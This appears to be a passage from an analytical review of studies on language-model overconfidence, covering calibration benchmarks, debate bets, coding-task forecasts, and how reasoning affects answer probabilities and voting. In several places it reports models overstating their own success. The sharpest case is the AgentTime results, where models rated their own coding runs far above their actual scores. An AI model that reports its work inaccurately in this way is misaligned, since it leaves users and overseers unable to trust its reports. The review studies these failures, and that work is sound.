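All the prompts except HaluEval's asked for some brief reasoning first.

On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Weighting the paper's separate results by the number of questions lowers confidence to about 81% and accuracy to about 72%, leaving the same nine-point gap. More than half of that gap comes from HaluEval, where about half the answers were deliberately false and the prompt told the model that the answer was its own. Accepting a false answer supplied in the prompt is a different failing from being overconfident in an answer the model produced. Without HaluEval, the gap is about six points.

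The next table shows each model's stated confidence minus its accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's results. Michael and colleagues classed the first five models as reasoning models.

| Model | LSAT-AR | HaluEval | BoolQ | LifeEval | SciQ | SAT-EN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 39 | 8 | 12 | −1 | −5 | −14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 44 | 8 | −4 | −5 | −16 |
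| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 3 | −4 | −7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 8 | 14 | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| o3 | −15 | 2 | −3 | 0 | −15 | −22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 38 | 37 | 12 | 27 | −10 | −21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 15 | 10 | 10 | −11 | −22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 8 | 15 | 10 | −3 | −10 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 24 | 8 | 5 | −5 | −14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51 | 12 | 12 | 19 | −1 | −6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 19 | 17 | 11 | 3 | 2 |

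All five models that Sun and colleagues tested were overconfident on their questions, but this does not hold for all models or all questions. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident overall, by about four points when tests are weighted by their number of questions, and was at most two points overconfident on any test. On the two easiest tests, SciQ and SAT-EN, ten of the 11 models were underconfident. The exception was the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was overconfident on all six tests.

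Some of the underconfidence may come from how the prompts asked for confidence. The SciQ and SAT-EN prompts required a probability for every option, adding up to 1, whereas the BoolQ prompts asked for a single figure. In 2023 tests by Xiong and colleagues, asking GPT-3.5 for several guesses also seems to have lowered its confidence. The format can't be the whole explanation, since overconfidence was largest on LSAT-AR, which also required a probability for every option.

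On LSAT-AR, four models got at least 95% right and the other seven got between 29% and 45%, so no model scored near the 59% average. The seven lower-scoring models were all overconfident, by at least 26 points. This split doesn't match the division into reasoning and chat models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed as a chat model, got 97% right, while the two Claude Sonnet models, classed as reasoning models, got 42% and 45%. Flash can reason at length before it answers and probably did so here. The Claude models probably ran without their optional extended reasoning.

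### Changing only the difficulty

Logic puzzles differ from science trivia in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model is told a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Guessing an 80-year-old man's age at death to within 20 years is much easier than guessing a newborn's to within one year.

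The researchers didn't need any actual deaths to score the answers. If the model guesses age *k* with a margin of *r* years, American life tables give its chance of being right:

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr)$$

*q* is the probability that someone of sex *s* who reaches a given age dies at that age, and *S* is the probability that someone already aged *a* survives to age *i*. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the value of *p* for the best possible guess. The best possible score averages 56.8% over all the questions.

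When the margin widened from one year to 20 years, the models' average confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while their real chance of being right rose from 9.6% to 92.0%. Confidence rose only a little over half as much as it should have.

The hard-easy coefficient in the table below measures how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. It would be 0 for a model whose confidence follows difficulty perfectly, and 1 for a model that always makes the best guess but states the same confidence regardless of difficulty.

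| Model | Real chance of being right | Stated confidence | ECE | Hard-easy coefficient | Strong signs of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 57% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 53% | 0.03 | 0.09 | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0% |
| o3 | 54% | 54% | 0.03 | 0.19 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 64% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54% | 50% | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0% |
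| GPT-4o | 55% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 64% | 0.12 | 0.78 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 72% | 0.19 | 0.87 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.94 | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53% | 80% | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0% |

The five reasoning models had an average coefficient of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. In the older tests on GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning reduced calibration error mostly by producing more right answers. Here the two groups' average scores were almost the same, 54.2% and 52.8%, so the reasoning models' better calibration must come from more accurate confidence figures.

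It is less clear that reasoning caused this. The life tables are public, so a model may have learned them in training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the written reasoning and judge whether each answer drew on specific values from the tables. The last column shows the share of answers with strong evidence of this, which was above 70% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding answers with any sign of recall barely changes the group averages, which become 0.20 and 0.73. But that leaves only 45 answers from R1, 36 from o3 and 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3's coefficient rises to 0.41.

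The two Claude Sonnet models had low coefficients with almost no strong signs of recall, so memorised tables don't explain their results. Judging by their LSAT-AR scores, they are also the models least likely to have reasoned at length. Their advantage over Claude Haiku 3 may come from being newer and more capable. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the most closely matched pair, since DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model. R1's coefficient was far lower (0.05 against 0.78), but R1 also showed the most signs of recall of any model. LifeEval therefore gives decent evidence that some recent models judge difficulty well, but weaker evidence that reasoning is the cause.

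### Whether the hard-easy effect is a statistical artifact

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the hard-easy effect reveals anything about judgment. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, object that researchers had paid too little attention to three statistical features of the data: regression effects, linear dependency and the ends of the scale.

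A simple case shows both regression effects and linear dependency. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right and always reports 80% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. By chance, it will get six out of ten on some quizzes and ten out of ten on others. A researcher who calls the low-scoring quizzes hard and the high-scoring ones easy will find 20 points of overconfidence on the hard quizzes and 20 points of underconfidence on the easy ones. The researcher has used the same score to classify each quiz and to calculate overconfidence, which is confidence minus score.

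The limits of the scale add to this. Someone who gets everything right can be underconfident but not overconfident, because confidence stops at 100%. If a judge's true belief is 98% and their reports miss it by ten points, equally often in each direction, the low reports are 88%. The high reports would be 108% but are capped at 100%, so the average report is 94%. Near 0%, the lower limit pushes the average report up in the same way.

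Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, showed that a model in which people hold perfectly calibrated beliefs but report them with random error can reproduce patterns that psychologists had attributed to bias. Critiques of this argument include *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000). Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the mathematical conditions for the hard-easy effect and concluded that judges of all types show it in almost all cases. If that is right, finding the effect in language models is unsurprising and doesn't show that they share a human bias.

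Sun and colleagues don't address the objection, but it mostly doesn't affect their main result. They averaged confidence and accuracy over all the questions, without sorting by score, and the end of the scale can't account for gaps as large as 22 to 59 points. The objection applies more to their comparison of gradients. Random error in confidence figures flattens the gradient, because part of each change in confidence then has nothing to do with accuracy. Error could therefore partly explain the people's gradient of 0.52 and their apparent advantage at low confidence. It can't explain gradients of 2.6, because it would make them smaller.

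The study by Xu and colleagues does not overcome the objection either. It sorted questions by difficulty partly according to the models' own accuracy. Its other measure, educational level, is fixed in advance but is a poor guide to how hard the questions are for the models, since Llama 3 and GPT-4o did about as well on college biology as on high school biology.

LifeEval deals with part of the problem. Its life tables set the difficulty of each question before any model answers, and they give exact probabilities instead of right-or-wrong outcomes, so lucky and unlucky scores can't create the effect. The ends of the scale still matter, because with a one-year margin the real chance is about 10%, which leaves a model far more room to overestimate than to underestimate. With a 20-year margin, the reverse is true. Michael and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out. They explain the effect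 by saying that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds less to difficulty than accuracy does, which is close to what the critics have said about people.

The differences between the models are harder to dismiss. All 11 answered the same questions on the same scale and had similar real chances of being right, yet their coefficients ranged from 0.05 to 1.00. Claude Haiku 3 stated almost the same confidence whether the task was easy or nearly impossible. Claude Sonnet 3.7's confidence changed more with difficulty, and the ends of the scale can't explain that difference.

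## Models that overestimate how well they will do

Researchers can also ask a model how well it will do on a whole task, such as winning a debate or fixing a software bug. Models are often more overconfident than people about single answers, which they have already written or are about to write in a few words. Success on a whole task depends on many steps, and the model may have to predict it before taking any of them.

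### Debates in which both sides expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy motions adapted from a world schools competition. Each of the 60 debates paired two different models, and each model gave an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. The two sides wrote each speech at the same time, so a model could read its opponent's earlier speeches but not the current one. After each speech, both models privately bet between 0 and 100 on their chance of winning.

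The average bet was 72.9% after the openings, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the final speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up claiming at least a 75% chance of winning.

Nobody needs to know who won to see that these bets are too high. If one side has a probability *p* of winning, the other has a probability of 1 − *p*. When they bet *a* and *b*, their errors add up to

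$$(a - p) + \bigl(b - (1 - p)\bigr) = a + b - 1$$

Two debaters' chances of winning add up to 100%, so if both bet 80%, their bets are too high by an average of 30 points, however good either debater was. By the same calculation, the models overestimated their chances by about 23 points after the openings and 33 points at the end.

The sum of the two bets doesn't show which side was wrong. If both sides bet 80% and their real chances are 80% and 20%, the first bet is right and the second is 60 points too high. Prasad and Nguyen asked six AI judges for verdicts, but the judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion also won about 70% of the time. Without reliable verdicts, we can't tell whether a model that bet high against another model was overconfident or skilled.

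Both sides of a debate can sometimes be justified in claiming more than a 75% chance of winning, because each had read its own latest speech but not its opponent's. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go too far in calling this a logical impossibility. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of debate: both sides speak well, only the first does, or only the second does. A side that speaks badly always loses, and two good speakers have even chances. A debater who has just spoken well then wins three times out of four and should bet 75%, so two perfectly calibrated debaters would both bet 75% in a third of their debates. One third is the most that calibration allows, so differences in information cannot explain why both sides bet that high in 61.7% of debates. The average bet is also good evidence of overconfidence, since calibrated bets must average 50% over many debates whatever each side has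 read.

In another 60 debates, each model faced a copy of itself, and the prompt said that its opponent was equally capable. The average bet still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. In a further set of debates, the prompt said that the chance of winning was exactly 50%. The average bet started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%, but no debate ended with both sides above 75%. The next table gives the average opening bets.

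| Model | Against other models | Against a copy | Against a copy, told 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79% | 77% | 56% |
| QwQ-32B | 79% | 71% | 50% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 70% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 67% | 57% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 75% | 55% | 49% |
| Qwen Max | 73% | 62% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72% | 71% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 69% | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 56% | 50% |
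| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65% | 43% | 36% |

According to the paper, all the models began overconfident, but Gemini 2.0 Flash bet less than 50% on average against its copy. Models also differed in the last column, even though their average was exactly 50.0%. Some of the later rise in those debates may have come from models such as Gemini and Qwen Max raising unusually low bets, but this can't explain why the final average was above 50%.

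Prasad and Nguyen found no evidence that reasoning models were more overconfident than chat models, but their figures suggest the opposite. The first three models in the table always reason at length, and they made the three highest opening bets against other models. Against copies of themselves, where skill can't justify a higher bet, they bet an average of 72.5%, compared with 60.5% for the other seven. Three models are too few to establish a link between reasoning and overconfidence.

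The bets may not match how likely the models thought they were to win. The prompt told the models to think of them as dollar amounts, and a gambler with a 60% chance at even odds might stake much more than $60 out of $100. But in debates between different models, when a model's private notes gave a probability, it was inconsistent with the bet only 9.4% of the time. Most of the bets therefore seem to be probabilities, although fewer than half of the private notes gave one to compare.

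Winning a debate means doing better than someone else, so these bets also measure overplacement. The models seem to have taken little account of who the opponent was. When Prasad and Nguyen falsely told them they faced a highly skilled debater, their opening bets averaged 63.9%, almost the same as against an equal. Their bets then rose by 6.7 points instead of 11.1. Prompting them to consider why the opponent might win limited the rise further, to about three points.

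College debaters also overestimated their chances of winning, putting them at 65% on average in an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite. Their estimates varied far more than the models' did, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for opening bets in debates between different models.

### Forecasting success on coding tasks

Coding tasks come with tests, so researchers can compare each forecast with the result. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The models gave these estimates without solving the tasks, which they attempted separately. Although the prompt warned that failure would be "a very costly mistake", every model predicted more successes than it achieved. The overestimates shrank steadily from the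 weakest Claude model to the strongest, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

Most of the models could distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance (AUROC above 0.5). Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. More capable Claude models did better than less capable ones, but most Claude models still scored below several Llama and GPT models.

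Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning for this test because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden chain of thought before predicting how well it would do.

In a second experiment, also without reasoning, each model received nine coding job offers in a row. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for correct code or lost $1 for incorrect code, and it learned the result before seeing the next offer. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer received.

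GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose, although it hadn't become better at identifying the tasks it could solve. Turning down offers at random would have earned nothing, so it must have had some ability to tell the tasks apart from the start, and that ability became profitable once it was more selective. Every model's average forecast remained above 50%, even after failures.

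Barkan and colleagues argue that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, and that this supports treating the forecasts as genuine. Each model accepted offers fairly consistently when its forecast was above a certain threshold. But this is better evidence that the order of the forecasts is genuine than that their level is. A model that added 20 points to every forecast could make the same decisions with a threshold 20 points higher. It would then appear more risk-averse in the analysis, and Barkan and colleagues did find risk aversion in every model. The models also wrote each forecast just before the decision in the same reply, which may have made the two more consistent.

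Only the third experiment allowed reasoning. It tested ten models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and gave a new forecast after every call. All ten overestimated their success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

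Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models' forecasts were about as good as other models' or worse, both in how much they overestimated and in how well they separated successes from failures. The researchers had expected reasoning models to do better. In the closest comparison, GPT-5.1 without reasoning separated successes from failures significantly better in its estimates after finishing than in its first forecasts. With medium reasoning effort, it did not improve significantly. The two modes may still have differed very little, so this doesn't show that reasoning made GPT-5.1's forecasts worse.

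### Forecasts compared with later reviews

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the finished work improves a model's estimate of success. They used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes 107 lines of code on average. One copy of a model wrote the fix, and other copies estimated the chance that it would pass the tests. One of these made its estimate before the work began and could read the code but not run it. Two others made theirs after the work was done; one reviewed the fix normally, and the other was told to look for bugs.

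| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the fix lowered Gemini's estimate considerably but had little effect on the other two models' estimates. All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, but with only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

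Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one example, the copy that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix required the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing copy estimated 82% after seeing a neat fix, which failed.

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but it didn't necessarily help identify bad fixes. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points for fixes that worked and 12 points for those that failed. Claude's fell by 8 points for fixes that worked and 16 for those that failed, which is more useful, although the difference was not statistically significant.

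Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates during the task, and these results differ from those of Barkan and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its real success rate of 27%. The estimates fell slightly more on tasks that the model went on to solve, so the drop wasn't a sign that it had noticed its failures. Barkan and colleagues had asked the model doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had another copy read the work so far and look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so neither study shows that confidence generally rises or falls during a task.

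The optimism extended to other models' work. On a subset of 25 tasks, Gemini gave its own fixes a 72% chance of success and GPT's a 91% chance, while GPT gave its own fixes 74% and Gemini's 51%. A bias toward its own work may therefore add to GPT's overconfidence, but it can't explain Gemini's.

Newer models also overrate their finished work. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 estimated their scores on ProgramBench, a set of coding tasks graded by hidden tests. Their estimates were 20 points too high on average and had little relation to the actual scores. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. On one task, two models recognized that the work had gone badly, but both estimated their scores at about 70%, when the actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

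### Measuring the three forms separately

Debate bets and pass-or-fail forecasts, like confidence in a single answer, can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because each is a single probability. Measuring overplacement separately also requires an estimate of how well others did.

Don Moore, the psychologist who, with Healy, distinguished the three forms, has designed a study to measure all three in people and language models. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's page for *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* (2026), the people and models guess other people's survey responses, as in the television quiz *Family Feud*, then estimate their own scores and those of others.

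Suppose a participant scores 6 out of 10 and the others average 7. If she estimates that she got 7 and they averaged 6, she overestimates her own score by one point. She also thinks she is one point ahead when she is one point behind, so she overplaces herself by two. If she instead estimates her own score correctly but thinks the others averaged 5, she still overplaces herself by two points without overestimating her score.

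The public summary doesn't include the study's method for measuring overprecision, but in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) describes one for a separate study. Participants give a probability for each possible value instead of a single estimate, and Moore compares the spread of these probabilities with that of the true distribution.

The summary of the survey-guessing study also does not specify whether the models compare themselves with people or with other models, which would affect what their overplacement means. The platform is collecting predictions of the results until November 30, 2026, and no results had appeared by early October.

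## Reasoning raises the probability given to wrong answers: the multiple-choice study

Comparing a reasoning model with a chat model rarely shows how reasoning affects confidence, because the two models usually differ in other ways. A cleaner test is to ask one model the same questions with and without reasoning. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multiple Choice Questions*, using MMLU, an exam benchmark of more than 15,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They tested seven chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 11B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Yi 1.5 9B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

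One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer. The other told the model to think step by step, in at least three steps, and then give the letter. Both prompts included the same example about a car's average speed, but only the reasoning prompt showed the working. The study measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the letter it chose.

### Confidence rises for right and wrong answers

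With reasoning, all seven models got more questions right and gave their chosen letters a higher average probability. The extra right answers alone could explain the higher probability, so Fu and colleagues looked at right and wrong answers separately. The average probability rose for both, but more for wrong answers. The wording in the paper's title changed from "even when they are wrong" in the first version to "especially when they are wrong" in the 2026 journal version.

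The larger rise for wrong answers is less striking because the models gave right answers a higher probability to begin with, which left them less room to rise. Suppose that reasoning has the same effect on every chosen answer, multiplying its odds by ten. An answer that starts at 90% goes to about 99%, a rise of 9 points, while one that starts at 60% goes to about 94%, a rise of 34 points. The order of the two answers is unchanged, so AUROC would not change.

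The two averages for wrong answers also cover different questions, because reasoning corrected some mistakes and introduced others. Another comparison in the paper partly avoids both problems by including only questions that the model got wrong when answering directly. Among these, the probability rose more when reasoning led to the right answer than when the model was still wrong. So the probability of an answer after reasoning was still somewhat related to whether it was correct, and the larger rise for wrong answers is probably due in part to their lower starting point.

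The rise appeared in almost every subject and was generally largest in the sciences, where reasoning also helps most. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning changed accuracy little and often lowered it, but the models still became much more confident in their wrong answers. Fu and colleagues suggest that models might do better on such questions by relying on "intuition", as doctors sometimes do in medical exams, though their experiment doesn't test that explanation.

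### Whether calibration gets worse

The journal version adds calibration scores and concludes that chain of thought makes calibration worse. Its table supports this for five of the seven models. The clearest case is Llama 3.1 8B, whose expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.11 to 0.28. But ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.18 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o.

These results are compatible with confidence rising in every model. If the models were overconfident in every confidence band, Llama's confidence rose by 17 points more than its accuracy, while GPT-4o's accuracy rose by two points more than its confidence. The GPT models may also have been nearly certain when they answered directly, leaving their confidence little room to rise.

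The two exceptions are the only commercial models in the study, and the five models that got worse all have 11 billion parameters or fewer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their models were small and that size might affect the result. Two exceptions are too few to show that larger models avoid the problem, but they do show that reasoning doesn't always worsen calibration.

The paper also gives results for only the questions where both prompts produced the same answer. On these, ECE rose for all seven models, including GPT-4o. Accuracy is the same under both prompts because the answers are the same, so the rise must come from a change in confidence.

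It also removes every question on which reasoning changed the answer, including all the mistakes it corrected. The remaining questions are probably easier than average, because a model is more likely to give the same answer twice when that answer is correct. Some rise in confidence would be reasonable on these questions, since two attempts agreed. But ECE rose too, which suggests that the models' confidence increased more than the agreement justified. Across all questions, reasoning slightly improved both GPT-4o's accuracy and its ECE, and that result is more relevant to someone deciding whether to let the model reason.

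The Brier scores need more care. The paper doesn't define its version, and some of its values are as high as 0.80. On the scale used so far, which runs from 0 to 1 and considers only the chosen answer, a model that is almost certain of everything has a Brier score close to its error rate. A score of 0.80 would then mean getting about 80% of the questions wrong, which is worse than guessing among four options. The values make sense if Fu and colleagues added up the squared errors for all the options:

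$$\text{Brier}_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to option *k* on question *i*, and *y* is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A wrong answer given 100% probability scores 2 instead of 1, because the errors on the wrong option and the right option each add 1. A model that is nearly certain of every answer and scores 0.80 would be wrong about 40% of the time, which is plausible for a small model. Comparing these figures with Brier scores from studies that use the 0-to-1 scale would make the models look about twice as bad as they are.

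### An answer predicted from the model's own argument

Fu and colleagues attribute the rise to what Welch and colleagues call implicit answer conditioning. After reasoning, the model predicts the answer letter from both the question and its own argument, so the probability may reflect how well the letter fits the argument more than how likely the letter is to be right.

The same point can be put in terms of probabilities. If *x* is the question, *r* a chain of reasoning and *a* an answer, the overall chance that the model gives that answer when it reasons is

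$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

The answer probability after reasoning is only the last term, *P*(*a* | *x*, *r*), for the one chain the model happened to write. Suppose 60% of its possible chains lead to B and 40% to C, and each chain makes its own conclusion 99% likely and the other 1% likely. Whichever chain the model writes, the researcher measures a probability of 99% for that chain's answer. Averaged over all the chains, the probability of B is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 60%. The model's uncertainty is now mostly about which chain it will write, and a single run can't reveal that.

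In one of the paper's two sample answers, the model has to say which of two actions are clearly morally wrong: telling a two-year-old to get out and never come back, and spending the grocery money on weed. It writes that the first is not considered wrong and the second is, then picks option C, "Not wrong, Wrong". Its mistake is the judgment about the toddler. Once the model has written both judgments, only option C matches them, so a high probability for C shows only that the model can match its conclusions to the list of options.

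The paper's other example fits the explanation less well. The question asks which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model correctly lists a rapid heartbeat as a symptom. It then lists bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, as well, because anaphylaxis "can cause a rapid heartbeat to slow down". It ends up calling all four options symptoms but still picks bradycardia, the correct answer. Its written reasoning contains no grounds for choosing that option over the other three, so the choice must depend partly on something the model did not write down.

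Fu and colleagues compare the effect to a finding from psychology that people become more confident in an answer after explaining it. They did not test any people, and they acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of the similarity.

Their study also doesn't test the explanation directly, because it never alters an argument to see how the probability changes. Welch and colleagues ran that kind of test on models that take images and text. They used 3,900 cases in which Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned its answer to a question about a picture in its reasoning before giving it. They blanked out every mention of the answer in the reasoning, kept the final answer and recomputed its probability.

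The study's main score was the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well a user could remove errors by discarding the least confident answers first. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The model's answer probabilities scored 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Blanking out explicit mentions of the answer in the reasoning raised the score to 0.48, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. So on these questions, the mentions of the answer caused most of the drop. The control worked less well on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, where blanking out random tokens made the ordering much worse, perhaps because it removed steps the solution needed.

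Welch and colleagues also ruled out reasoning length as the cause, since longer chains went with lower confidence. Their results show that reasoning makes answer probability worse at ranking answers as well as raising it, which the MMLU averages leave open. On MathVista, step-by-step prompting raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 64% to 70%, but the rejection ratio for answer probability fell from 0.43 to 0.22. In a version of the model trained to reason, accuracy was 80% and the ratio was 0.01, so its answer probabilities were almost useless for finding errors.

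Michael and colleagues had also planned to compare answer probability with stated confidence, but the problem spoiled this comparison too, because the models often stated the answer in their reasoning before giving it as their final answer. They still published the comparison for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Answer probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and slightly less well calibrated.

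Software that looks for hallucinations, or invented facts, often relies on token probabilities and similar signals. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found that chain of thought made hallucinations less frequent but harder for such software to detect, in both ordinary and reasoning models.

The explanation applies only to the probability of an answer token, so it doesn't contradict the finding by Yoon and colleagues that reasoning improves stated confidence.

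### Wrong answers that match each other

Running a model several times should reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in a single argument, but only if the model's mistakes vary from run to run. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether they do on Qwen3 8B and 32B, with reasoning mode on and off. Each model's weights, prompts and sampling settings were the same in both modes. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. The problems came from three mathematics sets (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice sets (GPQA-Diamond, which covers hard science, and MMLU-Pro, a ten-option successor to MMLU).

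The main measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random from the eight runs, are identical. If *n* runs are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, this is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

If six runs are wrong, with four giving 12 and two giving 15, then *C* is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. *C* would be 1 if all six gave the same wrong answer and 0 if all six differed.

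The table shows this probability and the share of problems the model got right in fewer than half of its runs, first with reasoning off and then with it on.

| Problems | Wrong answers match, 8B | Wrong answers match, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
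| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, the 8B model produced 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it. With reasoning, the model also made mistakes on fewer and harder problems, which could have produced the pattern by itself. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The probability rose with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, and all the comparisons come from two models in one family, so the evidence is the consistent direction of the differences.

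Matching errors are a problem for majority voting, also called self-consistency, which runs a model several times and returns its most common answer. An answer that is right but appears in only 30% of runs can still win if the errors are scattered, but if 50% of runs give the same wrong answer, adding runs makes that answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that on 198 hard science problems, voting raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 34% to 37%, but made it less likely to get the answer right on 57% of the individual problems. For a small Llama model, that share was 66%.

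In Althoubi's study, reasoning didn't make voting less useful overall. It made errors more alike, but it also reduced the share of problems that models mostly got wrong from an average of 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting raised accuracy by about one point for reasoning models and 3.5 points for other models. But the reasoning models started closer to 100%, and voting closed about a quarter of the remaining gap for both groups.

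Agreement still predicted correctness well with reasoning, though slightly less well than without it. On MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 for the 8B model and from 0.96 to 0.94 for the 32B model. On the other four sets combined, it fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model. Combining the sets probably exaggerates the fall. Without reasoning, the 8B model got 19% right on AIME and 76% on MMLU-Pro, so agreement's AUROC could be high partly because agreement was lower on hard sets than on easy ones. With reasoning, the accuracies were much closer together. Results for the individual sets are mixed. AUROC fell clearly on MMLU-Pro (from 0.85 to 0.72 for the 8B model) but barely changed on GPQA-Diamond. Althoubi writes that the non-reasoning mode "wins" on GPQA-Diamond, but the paper's table shows the reasoning mode very slightly ahead at both sizes.

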